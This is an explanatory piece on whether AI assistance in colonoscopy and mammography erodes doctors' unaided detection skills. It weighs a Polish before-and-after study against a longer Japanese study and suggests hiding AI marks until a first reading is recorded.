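Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the decline was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true decline could be small or very large.

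The study's main weakness is that it compared two periods. Sánchez lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations for the decline. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed over those months. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the centres randomly assigned later procedures to AI or no AI. If so, doctors were not reserving the AI for patients in whom they expected to find something, but the patients could still have differed from those seen before the AI was introduced.

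Detection could also have declined because doctors used to the AI's marks searched less carefully without them, rather than because they lost skill. Such doctors might recover quickly after a reminder or a few weeks without the system. Three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts. Showing how much detection would have changed anyway would require a study of comparable centres that used no AI over the same period.

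Other evidence is more encouraging. A Japanese-led team followed doctors for three years at a centre with AI in half its examination rooms, and compared their performance as they gained experience. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result a reassuring signal. Doctors who alternate between rooms with and without AI keep practising unaided, which may help explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Neither study examined radiologists, and searching a moving video differs from reading a mammogram.

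A decline in unaided skill would be hard to notice in a screening programme that always uses AI. Radiologists would still find most of the cancers that the AI marks, so overall detection might hardly change. The loss would appear when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Radiologists also get less practice when a programme needs 44 per cent fewer readings, unless fewer radiologists share them. Trainees who have always read with the AI's marks may never learn to search a whole image well.

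Sánchez proposes studying whether regular tests of unaided performance would work as a safety measure. If radiologists saw the AI's result only after a first reading, their everyday work would include such a test and keep them in practice. Each image would probably take longer, since the average reading time in Al-Bazzaz's experiment fell from 21 to 13 seconds when the AI's marks were visible from the start. But a programme could reduce the number of readings by sending low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, as MASAI did, and hide the AI's score and marks until that radiologist had recorded an opinion.
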